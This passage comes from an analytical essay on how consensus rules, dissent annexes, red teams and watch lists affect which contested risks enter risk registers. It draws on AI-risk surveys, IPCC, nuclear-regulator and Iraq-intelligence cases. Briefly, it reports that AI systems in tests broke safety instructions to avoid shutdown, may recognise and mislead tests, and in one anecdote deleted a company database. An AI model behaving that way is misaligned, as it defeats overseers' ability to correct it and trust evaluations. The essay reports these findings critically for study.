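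For example, a third of the experts might have said 60 per cent and the rest 2 per cent, which would give an average and spread close to the published ones. A register that required half its members to put the chance at 10 per cent or more would then reject a risk with one of the highest averages in the study.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obscures this disagreement. Its first takeaway is that 18 of 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes. In a footnote to the full paper, Saeri and colleagues more carefully explain that the figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Critics of consensus worry about summaries that understate dangers, but this one makes a disputed estimate sound more settled than it is.

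Each expert could name the three of 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent, more than any other risk, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent. If a risk had needed support from half the experts, the list would have been empty. This is partly because each expert had only three choices, so those who did not choose weapons may still have thought them important.

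Experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent met the test for consensus, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable", so a consensus test does not always favour moderate answers. But it is easier to agree on who would suffer if a risk materialised than on the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement about severity was greatest over how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. They say a lack of historical records made agreement especially hard on subjects such as AI welfare, loss of control, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

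#### Whether discussion changed the estimates

A Delphi study can give a disputed risk a lower rating if the people with the highest estimates reduce them after seeing that others disagree. Saeri and colleagues do not report whether the range of estimates narrowed between the first and last rounds, or in which direction the estimates moved. Two features of the study would complicate any comparison. The survey filled in experts' earlier answers for them in later rounds, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. And 58 experts left before the end, so the range could have narrowed because people with unusual views dropped out rather than changed their minds.

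A few experts commented on whether they had revised their judgements. One gave more weight to severe harm from an AI race after reading the other responses. Another raised the vulnerability rating for schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly", and a third kept an earlier judgement about environmental harm. None of these experts moved towards a milder view, but the researchers chose the published comments for their clarity and variety, so they don't show what most experts did.

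The procedure did keep the experts' dispute over loss of control visible, whereas an ordinary risk register has no space for such an exchange. Before the last round, experts who had rated this category could read an AI-generated summary of the comments, with the full comments below it. According to the summary, some experts considered such an event unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened, while others thought it implausible with current types of AI. One expert replied by criticising the sceptics' reasoning.

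### Broad categories

In a comment on AI pursuing its own goals, one expert described a programming assistant that deleted part of a company's database while trying to follow instructions. The expert then imagined the same mistake in an air passenger database, and finally an AI system that creates a virus in a laboratory and wipes out humanity. All three cases belong in the same category, so someone who expects a few deleted databases and someone who expects human extinction can both agree to list it. The swine flu experts' unanimous vote for vaccination in 1976 hid a similar difference.

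Broad categories soften a risk list slightly, because the extreme version of a hazard no longer has its own entry or probability. Another expert expected many limited AI systems, each pursuing a narrow goal badly, and thought a single superintelligent machine was unlikely within five years. This expert presumably put most of their points in the middle of the scale, while someone worried about a single machine would have put theirs at the two ends. The average of their answers combines predictions about different events.

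Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may mask important distinctions. They did not divide them further because the experts already had to rate severity in two scenarios, as well as the vulnerability and responsibility of many groups. Finer distinctions are possible, since the framework discussed above lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately. A survey could keep the 24 categories and ask for separate estimates of the extreme version only in the few where people disagree most.

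The top level of the severity scale also groups together outcomes as different as a financial loss of $100 billion, a million deaths and an "existential threat to humanity". The researchers suspect that some of these are not equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

### Why the estimates are so high

Forecasters have given much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the higher figure and about 2,000 times the lower one.

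Much of the gap comes from the definition of a catastrophe. One tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Costs that build up slowly can reach $100 billion without any disaster. One expert doubted that precautions could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion in five years. The researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

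The 24 estimates therefore mix tail risks with large everyday costs, which probably helps explain why even familiar harms passed 5 per cent. The researchers found that forecasts for a less extreme event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, were within a factor of ten of their own results.

The choice of experts may matter as much. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance, safety or risk research, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Someone who thinks the risks are negligible is unlikely to spend years working on them. The researchers also accepted volunteers and let participants nominate colleagues. They could track responses in two of their four recruitment channels, where they invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. If those 163 put a risk at 21 per cent on average and the other 663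 would have put it at 2 per cent, the average for all 826 would be about 6 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be unusually worried, and that people may be especially concerned about the subjects they know best, which were the only ones the volunteers rated for severity. Other research has found that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a good forecasting record do. This does not establish who is right about AI, since a good record on elections and wars may be a poor guide to how well someone can forecast an unprecedented technology.

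Such a panel can create the opposite problem from the one that worried Hansen, because sceptics may be in the minority among AI risk specialists. Anonymous answers protect the sceptics who take part, but they don't bring in those who never signed up. The people who choose the panel can therefore decide the result for a contested hazard before anyone chooses an agreement rule, because even a strict rule will let a hazard through if nearly everyone on the panel already believes in it.

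The separate estimates also do not determine the chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. If the 18 risks rated at 10 per cent or more were independent, that chance would be at least 85 per cent. If the catastrophes tended to happen together, for instance because the same AI race caused several of them, it could be little more than 20 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the figures, because they did not ask about the overall chance and expect the risks to be linked.

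### A risk that did not fit the form

AI welfare is the only one of the 24 risks that the researchers left out of their main charts. They asked about it like all the others, and 48 experts claimed some expertise in it. But none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale, which included deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, allowed for AI systems as victims. The researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights to AI systems, and the experts' comments showed that they found this difficult.

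The experts also disagreed about what they were rating. Some rated the risk that AI systems would suffer, while others rated the harm that people might do to themselves and society by wrongly treating machines as conscious. One expert was more than 99.999 per cent sure that there was no danger of AI suffering, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might suddenly cause far more suffering than all factory farming ever had. Another listed the neglect of AI welfare among their three most worrying risks.

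Saeri and colleagues published the ratings in a supplement, explained why they had left them out of the charts, and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk was unimportant. Most registers offer less explanation than this. AI welfare dropped out because the form had no place for the kind of harm it involves. Nobody voted to remove it, and a looser agreement rule would not have brought it back. A company register with columns only for money, injuries and reputation could leave out an unusual hazard for the same reason, without explaining the omission.

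The list format does not explain why only two of the repository's 74 documents mention AI welfare. Slattery and colleagues describe it as an emerging subject that deserves attention until scientists can confidently rule out sentience in advanced AI systems. Nearly all the documents date from the years since 2020, when researchers had only begun to take the subject seriously. Other authors may have considered it and thought it absurd, but a finished list rarely shows that.

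### What an international panel agreed to publish

The UN's scientific panel on AI works under something closer to an agreement rule. Its 40 members come from every region and include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. They serve in a personal capacity, so their governments did not negotiate the text line by line as they do at the IPCC. In the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, July 2026), the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. They presumably mean "unanimous", since they add that nobody has to endorse every point.

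The panel included catastrophic risks despite this rule. It warns in its executive summary that the gap between fast-improving AI and weak methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also mentions that people with little expertise could use AI maliciously in fields such as biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that there are no reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel expects testing to become harder, because leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and could produce misleading results.

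The co-chairs were blunter in a press release from the United Nations (2026). The panel had written that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, will obey their instructions. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science offers no guarantee against AI causing a catastrophe, whether by itself or in the hands of people who mean harm. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. The executive summary does not mention a threat to the human species.

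The need for agreement may have softened the report's wording. Forty people who could not agree that AI threatens humanity might well have agreed that current safeguards are unreliable. But the co-chairs were speaking to journalists, and people usually choose stronger words for a press release than for a scientific assessment. The two also published a personal message with the report, which let them express views without committing the other 38. To show that the need for agreement weakened the wording, someone would have to compare the published text with earlier drafts or with the members' private views.

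The executive summary also gives no probability for any catastrophe and does not indicate whether the members disagreed about one, although the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements as well as consensus. A minister who reads it will learn that a catastrophe is possible, but not whether most of the 40 members think the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The IPCC's 2007 summary left a similar gap about rapid ice flow, but it did state that there was no consensus.

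#### Leaving the text to a chair and writers

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which had an interim version in 2024 and full editions in 2025 and 2026. Governments and international bodies nominate experts to advise on it, but the independent writers decide what it contains and do not need each government's approval. Saeri and colleagues cite it as a catalogue of threats ranging from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control.

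The 2025 International AI Safety Report described the dispute over loss of control. It reported general agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable of it, but great disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe. A sceptic could accept this passage as an accurate account of what other people believed. The IPCC's 2021 summary similarly included a disputed collapse of the ice sheets, marked as a low-confidence possibility.

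The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, which was published anyway. Under a procedure like the IPCC's, a single government could have held up individual sentences until the writers found wording it would accept. But a government can more easily ignore a text it has not approved, and the US government oversees many of the leading AI companies.

### Which comparisons would separate omission from softening

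None of the large lists leaves out loss of control. It appears in the repository, which requires no agreement, and in the UN report, which required the broad agreement of 40 people. There is somewhat better evidence that lists soften their descriptions of it, since the most severe version has no separate entry in the Delphi study and no probability in the UN panel's summary. But the Delphi study set its broad categories before any expert had answered, so a need for agreement cannot have caused the missing entry. An agreement requirement might have weakened the wording only in the UN summary.

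These lists may also be a poor guide to ordinary registers, because specialists in AI risk write them. A risk workshop at a water company or a hospital might include one such specialist or none. If loss of control is missing from the resulting register, that may be because nobody raised it, or because the person who did was speaking to colleagues who had never thought about it.

Researchers could test for omission by applying the method of Patt's study of climate reports to the repository's 74 documents. They would classify the documents by how many people had to approve each one, then check whether those written by committees mention loss of control less often than those written by a few authors. They would also need to compare mentions of everyday harms such as discrimination, because committees might write shorter lists overall. But the sample is small. If the 15 documents that Slattery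 and colleagues class as reports all came from committees, and 40 per cent of them mentioned loss of control compared with 60 per cent of the other 59, the gap could easily be due to chance.

The Delphi study's data are public, so a quicker test would be to apply different entry rules to the experts' individual estimates. One rule might list a risk if the average estimated chance of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent, another if half the experts put it at 10 per cent or more, and a third if nine-tenths do. If critics of agreement rules are right, the stricter rules should remove disputed risks such as loss of control before familiar ones such as fraud, even when the disputed risks have higher averages. The same data could show whether people with high estimates lowered them between rounds, if the comparison included only experts who finished the study.

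Testing whether a consensus requirement softens register entries would take an experiment, because any softening happens while people are writing. Researchers could recruit AI specialists and sceptics, ask each of them privately for the probability and likely death toll of a sudden loss of control over AI, and randomly assign them to panels that each write a register entry for that event. Some panels would need approval from every member, some from a majority and some only from the chair. If the panels that needed unanimity consistently described a milder event than their members had privately predicted, and the other panels did not, the approval rule would be the likely cause.

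## How dissent annexes and minority opinions have worked

An institution can require consensus and still record disagreement in a dissent annex, a published section that sets out members' objections to the main text, with reasons and often names. Some courts do the same with minority opinions. Justice Miura's dissent on Fukushima did not help the residents who lost the case, but his published reasons still show why he thought the scientific doubts did not excuse the delay. A risk register could use an annex for a hazard that two people in ten consider real, without giving it the same standing as one that everybody accepts.

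### Choices in designing a dissent record

An organization that allows formal dissents has to decide who may file them. Limiting them to committee members excludes specialists lower in the organization, while opening them to everyone means somebody has to read the weak objections along with the good ones. The co-chairs of the UN's AI panel could publish a personal message beside the agreed report, but the other 38 members could not.

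Naming dissenters helps readers see whether a dissent comes from the person who knows most about the subject or from someone with an interest in the outcome. It also exposes dissenters to their colleagues' annoyance. Requiring evidence keeps out hunches, but there will be little ordinary evidence for a hazard that has never occurred, so the rule has to allow a reasoned account of how the harm would come about.

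A written reply from the main authors takes time, but without one the reader has two competing claims and little help choosing between them. The designers must also decide whether to include the dissent in the short summary that ministers or directors read, or only at the back.

| | IPCC summaries | EU medicines committee | US nuclear regulator | 2002 US estimate on Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may dissent | Governments | Committee members | Any employee or contractor | Intelligence agencies |
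| Named | Yes | Yes | Usually, but staff can file anonymously | Yes, in the classified version |
| Reasons | Sometimes | Required | Required | Given |
| Written reply | No | No separate reply | Yes, with a right of appeal | No |
| Visible in the summary | Yes, as a footnote | Yes, as a note that the decision was by majority | Separate case summaries | Mostly in the classified version, barely in the public one |

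### Footnotes at the IPCC

If members of the IPCC cannot reach consensus on a report, its rules require that "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded" (IPCC, 1998). Scientific disagreements belong in the report, and disputes about policy or procedure belong in the record of the meeting. In a conference talk, *Aspiring to consensus*, the panel's chair, Jim Skea (2025), said that lead authors must also record scientifically or technically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. The lead authors therefore decide which minority views count as valid.

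Governments rarely record such dissents, but Skea gives two examples from the 2007 summary on limiting climate change. The summary stated that nuclear power could supply 18 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 16 per cent in 2005, at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne. A footnote records that Austria could not agree, but gives no reason that readers could check. According to World Nuclear News' *IPCC sees role for nuclear energy*, Austria worried that the panel was projecting a large increase in nuclear generation, since total demand for electricity would also grow. Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects and quoted a passage from the full report to show that costs rise significantly once the other possible uses of the land are counted, so readers can check its objection.

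In 2018, when the panel approved its special report on 1.5 °C of warming, Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' climate pledges. The United States recorded that approving the summary did not mean endorsing its findings. In none of these four dissents did a government warn of a hazard that the scientists had left out or played down. Governments have mostly used the clause to distance themselves from a text, and these cases are not evidence that it preserves contested tail risks.

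The 2007 report's passages on Antarctic ice were a weaker record of dissent because they included the words "no consensus" but not the competing estimates.

### Medicines and nuclear power

The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines advises the European Commission on whether to authorise new drugs. EU law requires the committee to seek a scientific consensus and, if it fails, to set out the majority and divergent positions in its opinion, with the grounds for each. The dissenting members sign a statement, which the agency publishes with its assessment. The recommendation also states whether the committee reached it by consensus or by majority, so someone who reads nothing else will still know about a split. Because the dissenters' names and reasons and each drug's later history are public, researchers could check how often the minority was right, which is impossible for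 a risk workshop that keeps no record.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear plants, has published more about the results of its system. Its staff can refuse to concur with a draft while it is circulating, and can file a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has settled its position. Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), a panel of employees who know the subject reviews the opinion. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision to the filer, who may appeal.

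Few people use the NRC's dissent process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 opinions since 2004, in an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) describes how a panel of five managers and a union representative read all 47 dissents filed since 1994 to identify filers who deserved recognition. The panel judged 13 of the dissents significant enough to merit it, including six whose filers had already been rewarded, and credited two with changing and improving regulatory decisions. More of the 47 may have done so, since the panel did not trace every outcome.

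A dissent can lead to improvements even when reviewers reject its main claim. The NRC (2006) reported that it accepted nine dissenting opinions between May 2004 and the end of 2005 and had closed two of them. In one, the filer questioned whether staff had properly reviewed an analysis of metal fatigue at the Oconee nuclear plant. The reviewers found that they had, but recommended that inspectors look at the issue again and that the agency improve how it judges the significance of problems. The other case led to broader assessments of mock attacks on nuclear plants. Six more cases were still open, so these two are weak evidence of the usual result, and in both the agency was reviewing its own work.

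### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while the US government was making its case against Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The agencies completed it in about three weeks, on 1 October. In the opening summary, they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

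Three agencies dissented on particular points. On 4 October the Central Intelligence Agency released a public white paper on the same subject.

| Majority claim | Who disagreed, and why | Place in the classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | State Department's intelligence bureau: the evidence was inadequate | Summary, with a longer statement at its end | "Most analysts" held the majority view; bureau not named |
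| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium | Energy Department and State's bureau: the tubes were probably for something else, which State's bureau thought was artillery rockets | Summary and an annex | "Some" specialists disagreed; neither agency named |
| Iraq had sought uranium in Africa | State's bureau: "highly dubious" | A passage about the tubes, dozens of pages from the claim | Claim and dissent both absent |
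| Iraq was developing drones probably intended to deliver biological weapons | Air Force intelligence: mainly for reconnaissance | Summary | Dissent left out |

The white paper also left out phrases such as "we judge", which had marked the claims as opinions. The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that these changes had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

In the dispute over the tubes, the specialists were in the minority, because the Energy Department's laboratories had the government's leading experts on centrifuges. A reader who saw only "most" and "some" would not know this and would naturally side with "most".

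Congress voted to authorise force a week after the white paper appeared. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the classified estimate's five-page summary. Most of the dissents were in that summary, so the document's length only partly explains what happened. Length does matter for the African uranium claim, because State's doubts appeared far from the claim itself. President George W. Bush repeated the claim in his January 2003 State of the Union address, attributing it to the British government. That July a White House official said neither Bush nor the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the footnotes.

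Bush may have known about the dispute over the tubes, however. National Journal reported in 2006 that a one-page summary prepared for him in October 2002 mentioned that Energy and State disagreed. In the same speech, Bush presented the tubes as suitable for making nuclear weapons and did not mention the disagreement. If the report is right, the dissent reached the President, and publishing it in full might have had more effect than informing him, because members of Congress and journalists could then have asked about it.

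After the invasion, American inspectors found no active nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were for rockets. They also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Recording dissent could not have exposed that mistake, because no agency, including State's bureau, had dissented from that part of the estimate.

The dissenters in this case were sceptics, and the hazard the majority had listed largely did not exist. A dissent annex can protect people who doubt a widely accepted risk as well as those who fear an unlikely catastrophe. Simply lowering the number of votes needed for an entry would not have helped the Energy Department's experts, who were objecting to an entry.

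### Publishing the range of opinion

Numerical estimates can record a disagreement more precisely than footnotes. *Scientific consensus-seeking* suggests that the IPCC could have handled its 2007 dispute over sea level by asking specialists individually for their estimates, a method called expert elicitation. Structured expert judgement is a version in which organisers also test the specialists and give more weight to those who score well.

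In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level under different amounts of warming. For each quantity, the experts gave a middle estimate, a low figure that they thought the truth had a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

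The experts also answered test questions from their own field to which the organisers knew the answers. The weighting method, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, rewards accuracy first. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true answer about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only ten times is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do so badly about once in 140,000 attempts. That expert's weight falls to almost zero. Among the accurate experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight, because a range from zero to infinity would always contain the answer but be useless.

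The organisers then average the experts' probability curves using these weights. As with the mean in the earlier example of nine sceptics and one alarmed expert, a high estimate from someone with a decent weight stays in the upper tail, whereas a median could remove it.

For 5 °C of warming, the middle estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, but the experts' combined curve gave a 5 per cent chance of more than 178 centimetres. With warmer seawater and melting glaciers included, the corresponding total was above 2 metres, and Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider rises of that size. No expert had to persuade the others that such a rise was likely. The IPCC later based the low-confidence curve in its 2021 report partly on the study.

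The test questions can cover only things that somebody has already measured. An expert may be an excellent judge of recent ice loss but have no special insight into a collapse that nobody has seen. The combined curve also doesn't show how the experts' views differ. Twenty-two uncertain experts can produce much the same curve as 19 confident optimists and three confident pessimists, so a register that uses this method should also publish the individual ranges.

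### Strategic dissent and false balance

Someone could file a dissent to delay a decision or protect an interest, but the IPCC's experience suggests that a written dissent does less damage than a veto. During the 2018 negotiations, Saudi Arabia held up a passage stating that countries' pledges would fail to limit warming to 1.5 °C. IPCC chairs can override one or a few objecting countries and record the objection in a footnote. According to a participant quoted in The Daily Star's *S Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report*, the Saudis backed down when they were about to be named in such a footnote. They still put their disagreement about the pledges on the formal record, where it did the scientists no harm. The Saudis seem to have found being named less attractive than having a veto, though one anonymous participant is thin evidence for their motive.

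An annex can also make a fringe view look as well supported as the majority view. The obvious remedy is to publish how many people hold each view and what they know about the subject. The IPCC's members disagree even about this. At a meeting in March 2026, Germany and France complained that the records of earlier sessions did not name the countries that had spoken. India replied that numbers for and against were irrelevant because the panel works by consensus, and Saudi Arabia opposed counting speakers. The members could not agree and put off approving the records of three sessions (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)*, 2026).

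In the Iraq case, the centrifuge experts were outnumbered, so counting supporters would not have been enough. A register entry needs to record the dissenter's expertise as well as the number of supporters.

### Reprisals against dissenters

Fear of punishment could keep the most useful dissents out of an annex. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of this problem. In a 2015 survey, about 15 per cent of employees were unwilling to use the formal dissent processes, and 82 per cent of those gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. The share of staff who thought it safe to speak up had risen from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent.

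It is harder to establish how often dissenters are punished. Auditors found in 2010 that several employees had received lower performance ratings just after refusing to concur with a draft, but could not show that the refusal was the cause. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports figures that the agency had blacked out. All the filers who answered a 2016 survey about differing professional opinions reported a negative consequence, although Lochbaum, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, acknowledged that there may have been only one such filer. The NRC's study found about five reports of reprisal in three years. When the agency surveyed filers for its 2014 review, all nine who replied said that managers had heard their views, and six had received awards, but the survey covered only people who still worked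 at the agency.

Anonymous filing only partly protects dissenters. The agency accepts anonymous differing professional opinions through a manager or the programme's coordinator, but in a small team colleagues can probably guess who wrote a detailed technical objection. An annex could instead publish the dissenter's qualifications and leave the name with someone outside the line of management.

### Dissent as a substitute for action

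A manager can record an objection, thank the person who raised it and change nothing. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, found wide agreement at the nuclear regulator that it would keep its dissent processes even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to be heard. That is a decent reason for a personnel policy but a weaker one for a risk register, which exists to prevent harm. Harrison also found that people who had filed dissents worried mainly about the process's effectiveness, while those who had to decide on them worried mainly about its efficiency. Harrison concluded that the process had to become more effective and use fewer staff hours.

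A dissent can become pointless if its review takes too long. One of two emergency generators for a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with a single generator, and the owner asked for up to 21 days and then 62. Staff filed formal dissents against the regulator's approval, as Lochbaum (2017) recounts in *NRC's Decision Making*. The regulator historically aimed to resolve such dissents within 135 business days, or about six months, so even a review that finished on time would probably have ended after the reactor no longer needed the permission.

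Others object that dissents take too much time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced nuclear energy, wanted differing views heard without using disproportionate resources. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its target for reviewing a case from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and a new screening tool directs more resources to issues that matter more for safety. The agency receives about ten cases a year or fewer, so the old burden came from long reviews rather than many objections.

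Faster reviews would help in a case like Palo Verde. The screening is riskier for contested tail risks, because the dissenter and the agency often disagree about how significant the hazard is. If the screeners use the majority's probability, they will give the least attention to the dissents that challenge it most. They could screen on the dissenter's estimate instead, and spend a day or two checking whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

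### A specimen entry

The entry below is an imagined annex to a risk register at Fukushima Daiichi in July 2008, when TEPCO put off protective measures and asked civil engineers for their view. The scientific findings are real, but the filers, the reply, the precautions and the review date are invented. The probabilities come from the earlier rough calculation for a believer in the government committee's theory and for a sceptic.

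| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A tsunami from an earthquake off Fukushima floods the reactor site and disables emergency power |
| Main register | Not listed. The civil engineers' method places no tsunami source off Fukushima |
| Dissent | The government's earthquake committee thinks such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. Water could reach 15.7 metres, and the reactor buildings stand at 10 metres |
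| Filed by | Two of the company's tsunami specialists, named |
| Estimated chance | Dissenters: about 2 in 1,000 a year. Sceptics: about 2 in 10,000 a year |
| Owner's reply | The committee graded its own findings as slightly low in reliability, and experts dispute two of the three past earthquakes it relied on |
| What would change minds | Dated layers of sand left inland by earlier tsunamis |
| Precautions meanwhile | Put a spare generator and switchgear on higher ground; get a price for watertight doors |
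| Line in the board's summary | "Tsunami flooding: specialists disagree, with estimates from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000 a year" |
| Next review | January 2009, by the board |

The sceptics' figure is the most useful line in the table because it would have made them state how improbable they thought the flood was, and because even 2 in 10,000 a year is high for an event that could wreck several reactors. The case for the precautions does not depend on who is right about the earthquakes. The protection offered by the sea wall that the Supreme Court considered depended on the direction of the water, but a generator far enough uphill would have stayed dry regardless. It would have helped only if the cables and switchgear connecting it to the reactors had also survived.

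## How red teams and watch lists have worked

A dissent annex depends on someone inside the institution being willing to object. If everyone in the workshop shares the same belief, as Britain's pandemic planners largely did, nobody will file a dissent. A red-team register addresses this by asking outsiders which risks they would have listed. A watch list helps a lone insider, who no longer has to persuade a majority before anyone investigates the hazard.

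### How a red-team register would work

Red teams usually criticise an existing plan. For a register, they would write their own list of hazards before seeing the official one, because people who have read a list tend to argue about its entries and forget to ask what is missing. The procedure has five steps.

1. The institution gives the outsiders its remit and its data, but not its register.
2. Each outsider separately writes down hazards, with a short account of how each would cause harm and a rough probability and severity. The team's list includes every hazard that a member can explain, without a vote.
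3. Someone matches the two lists and marks the hazards that appear on only one, as well as those that appear on both with very different severities.
4. The owner of each hazard answers every difference in writing, by accepting it, sending it for study or rejecting it with reasons. If the hazard has no owner, a senior manager answers.
5. The board sees the differences and the answers together, and repeats the exercise after a year or two with some new outsiders.

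Comparing outsiders' severity figures with the register's would show where the register had understated a risk. If an outsider in 2017 had listed a coronavirus pandemic with 100,000 deaths, the health department would have had to explain why its own register went no higher than 100 deaths.

Comparing two lists written separately also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and checking what share of the next is marked. Suppose the official register has 60 hazards, the red team lists 40, and 30 appear on both. The register then contains three-quarters of the red team's hazards, and if it also contains three-quarters of all hazards, there are 80 in total. The two lists together name 70, so about ten are on neither. Insiders and outsiders read the same news and tend to think of the same hazards, which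 makes this estimate too low, while entries that aren't real hazards make it too high.

### How a watch list would work

A watch list is easier to add hazards to than the main register. One or two people can add a hazard if they can explain how it would cause harm. The entry lists something that would take little time or money to find out, who will find it out, and a review date. At the review, the group moves the hazard to the main register, keeps it on the watch list, or removes it and records why.

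At the hospital whose committee was split over the collapse of its only supplier of a vital drug, a single pharmacist could put that hazard on the watch list. The first action, asking the supplier how many factories make the drug and counting the weeks of stock, might take a morning. If the pharmacist found a second factory and six months of stock, they could close the entry and note why, so that next year's committee would not have to repeat the argument.

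The amount of work a watch list creates depends on how many false entries it attracts. In the earlier example of ten members and 100 candidate hazards, if three endorsements put a hazard on the main register and one or two put it on the watch list, the watch list would hold about 38 hazards, of which on average 0.8 would be real. At three days' work each, they would take 114 days a year, about half of one person's time. That is a lot of time for flooded basements but not for hazards that could close the hospital, so it makes sense to reserve the watch list for severe hazards.

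### Outsiders with power over the budget

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft, lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because the main contractor supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones. Young told the House Science Committee, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, that the oversight, testing and independent analysis that prevent such mistakes had all been deficient.

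*Managing Risks* (2012), a Harvard Business Review article by Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory challenges its engineers. A risk review board of independent technical experts questions each project's designs, risk estimates and precautions. Gentry Lee, the laboratory's chief systems engineer, called the result "a culture of intellectual confrontation". The full board needs to meet only once or twice a year, and its head meets the project leader every quarter.

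The board also decides how much money and time each part of a project must hold in reserve. A small extension of an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10 to 20 per cent, and a component that has never worked reliably on Earth might need 50 to 75 per cent. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that could not set aside the reserves, so a project leader cannot ignore the board as a manager can ignore a dissent.

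Unlike many red teams, the board sees the designs, understands them and controls something the engineers want. But its members and the engineers broadly agree on the physics and find out within a few years who was right, and neither is true of people who disagree about a possible catastrophe. Kaplan and Mikes also chose JPL as a good example and did not compare its missions with those of a similar laboratory that had no such board.

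Too much outside review can hinder a project. According to NASA (2013), its projects once answered to several review teams at a time, whose members sometimes outnumbered a project's managers and took up too much of their attention. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the agency replaced these teams with a single standing review board.

### Britain's red teams since the pandemic

In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK's four governments use red teams, recruited from outside government and the civil service, to challenge their preparations for the largest emergencies. It argued that outsiders can question accepted views without fearing for their careers. It also wanted each team to include people who know little about the subject but are good at analysing arguments, since specialists might share the planners' assumptions.

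The UK Ministry of Defence published guidance on red teams in 2010, and in 2011 a review led by the government's chief scientific adviser recommended them for high-impact, low-probability risks. Expert "challenge groups" worked on the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, but the assessments still underestimated what a new disease could do.

One reason may be that officials decided what the outsiders discussed, so the outsiders could not add a hazard to a list themselves. The Inquiry heard that a group of behavioural scientists had a narrow remit and little say in what it examined. The government's committee on new respiratory viruses responded to requests from the health department and did not advise on hypothetical future diseases. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry it would have been very surprising for a scientific committee to raise something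 as drastic as a lockdown unless a senior politician had asked.

The Inquiry and many of its witnesses blamed groupthink, but Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, and the historian Claas Kirchhelle rejected that explanation. If they were right, red teams would have made less difference than the Inquiry supposed.

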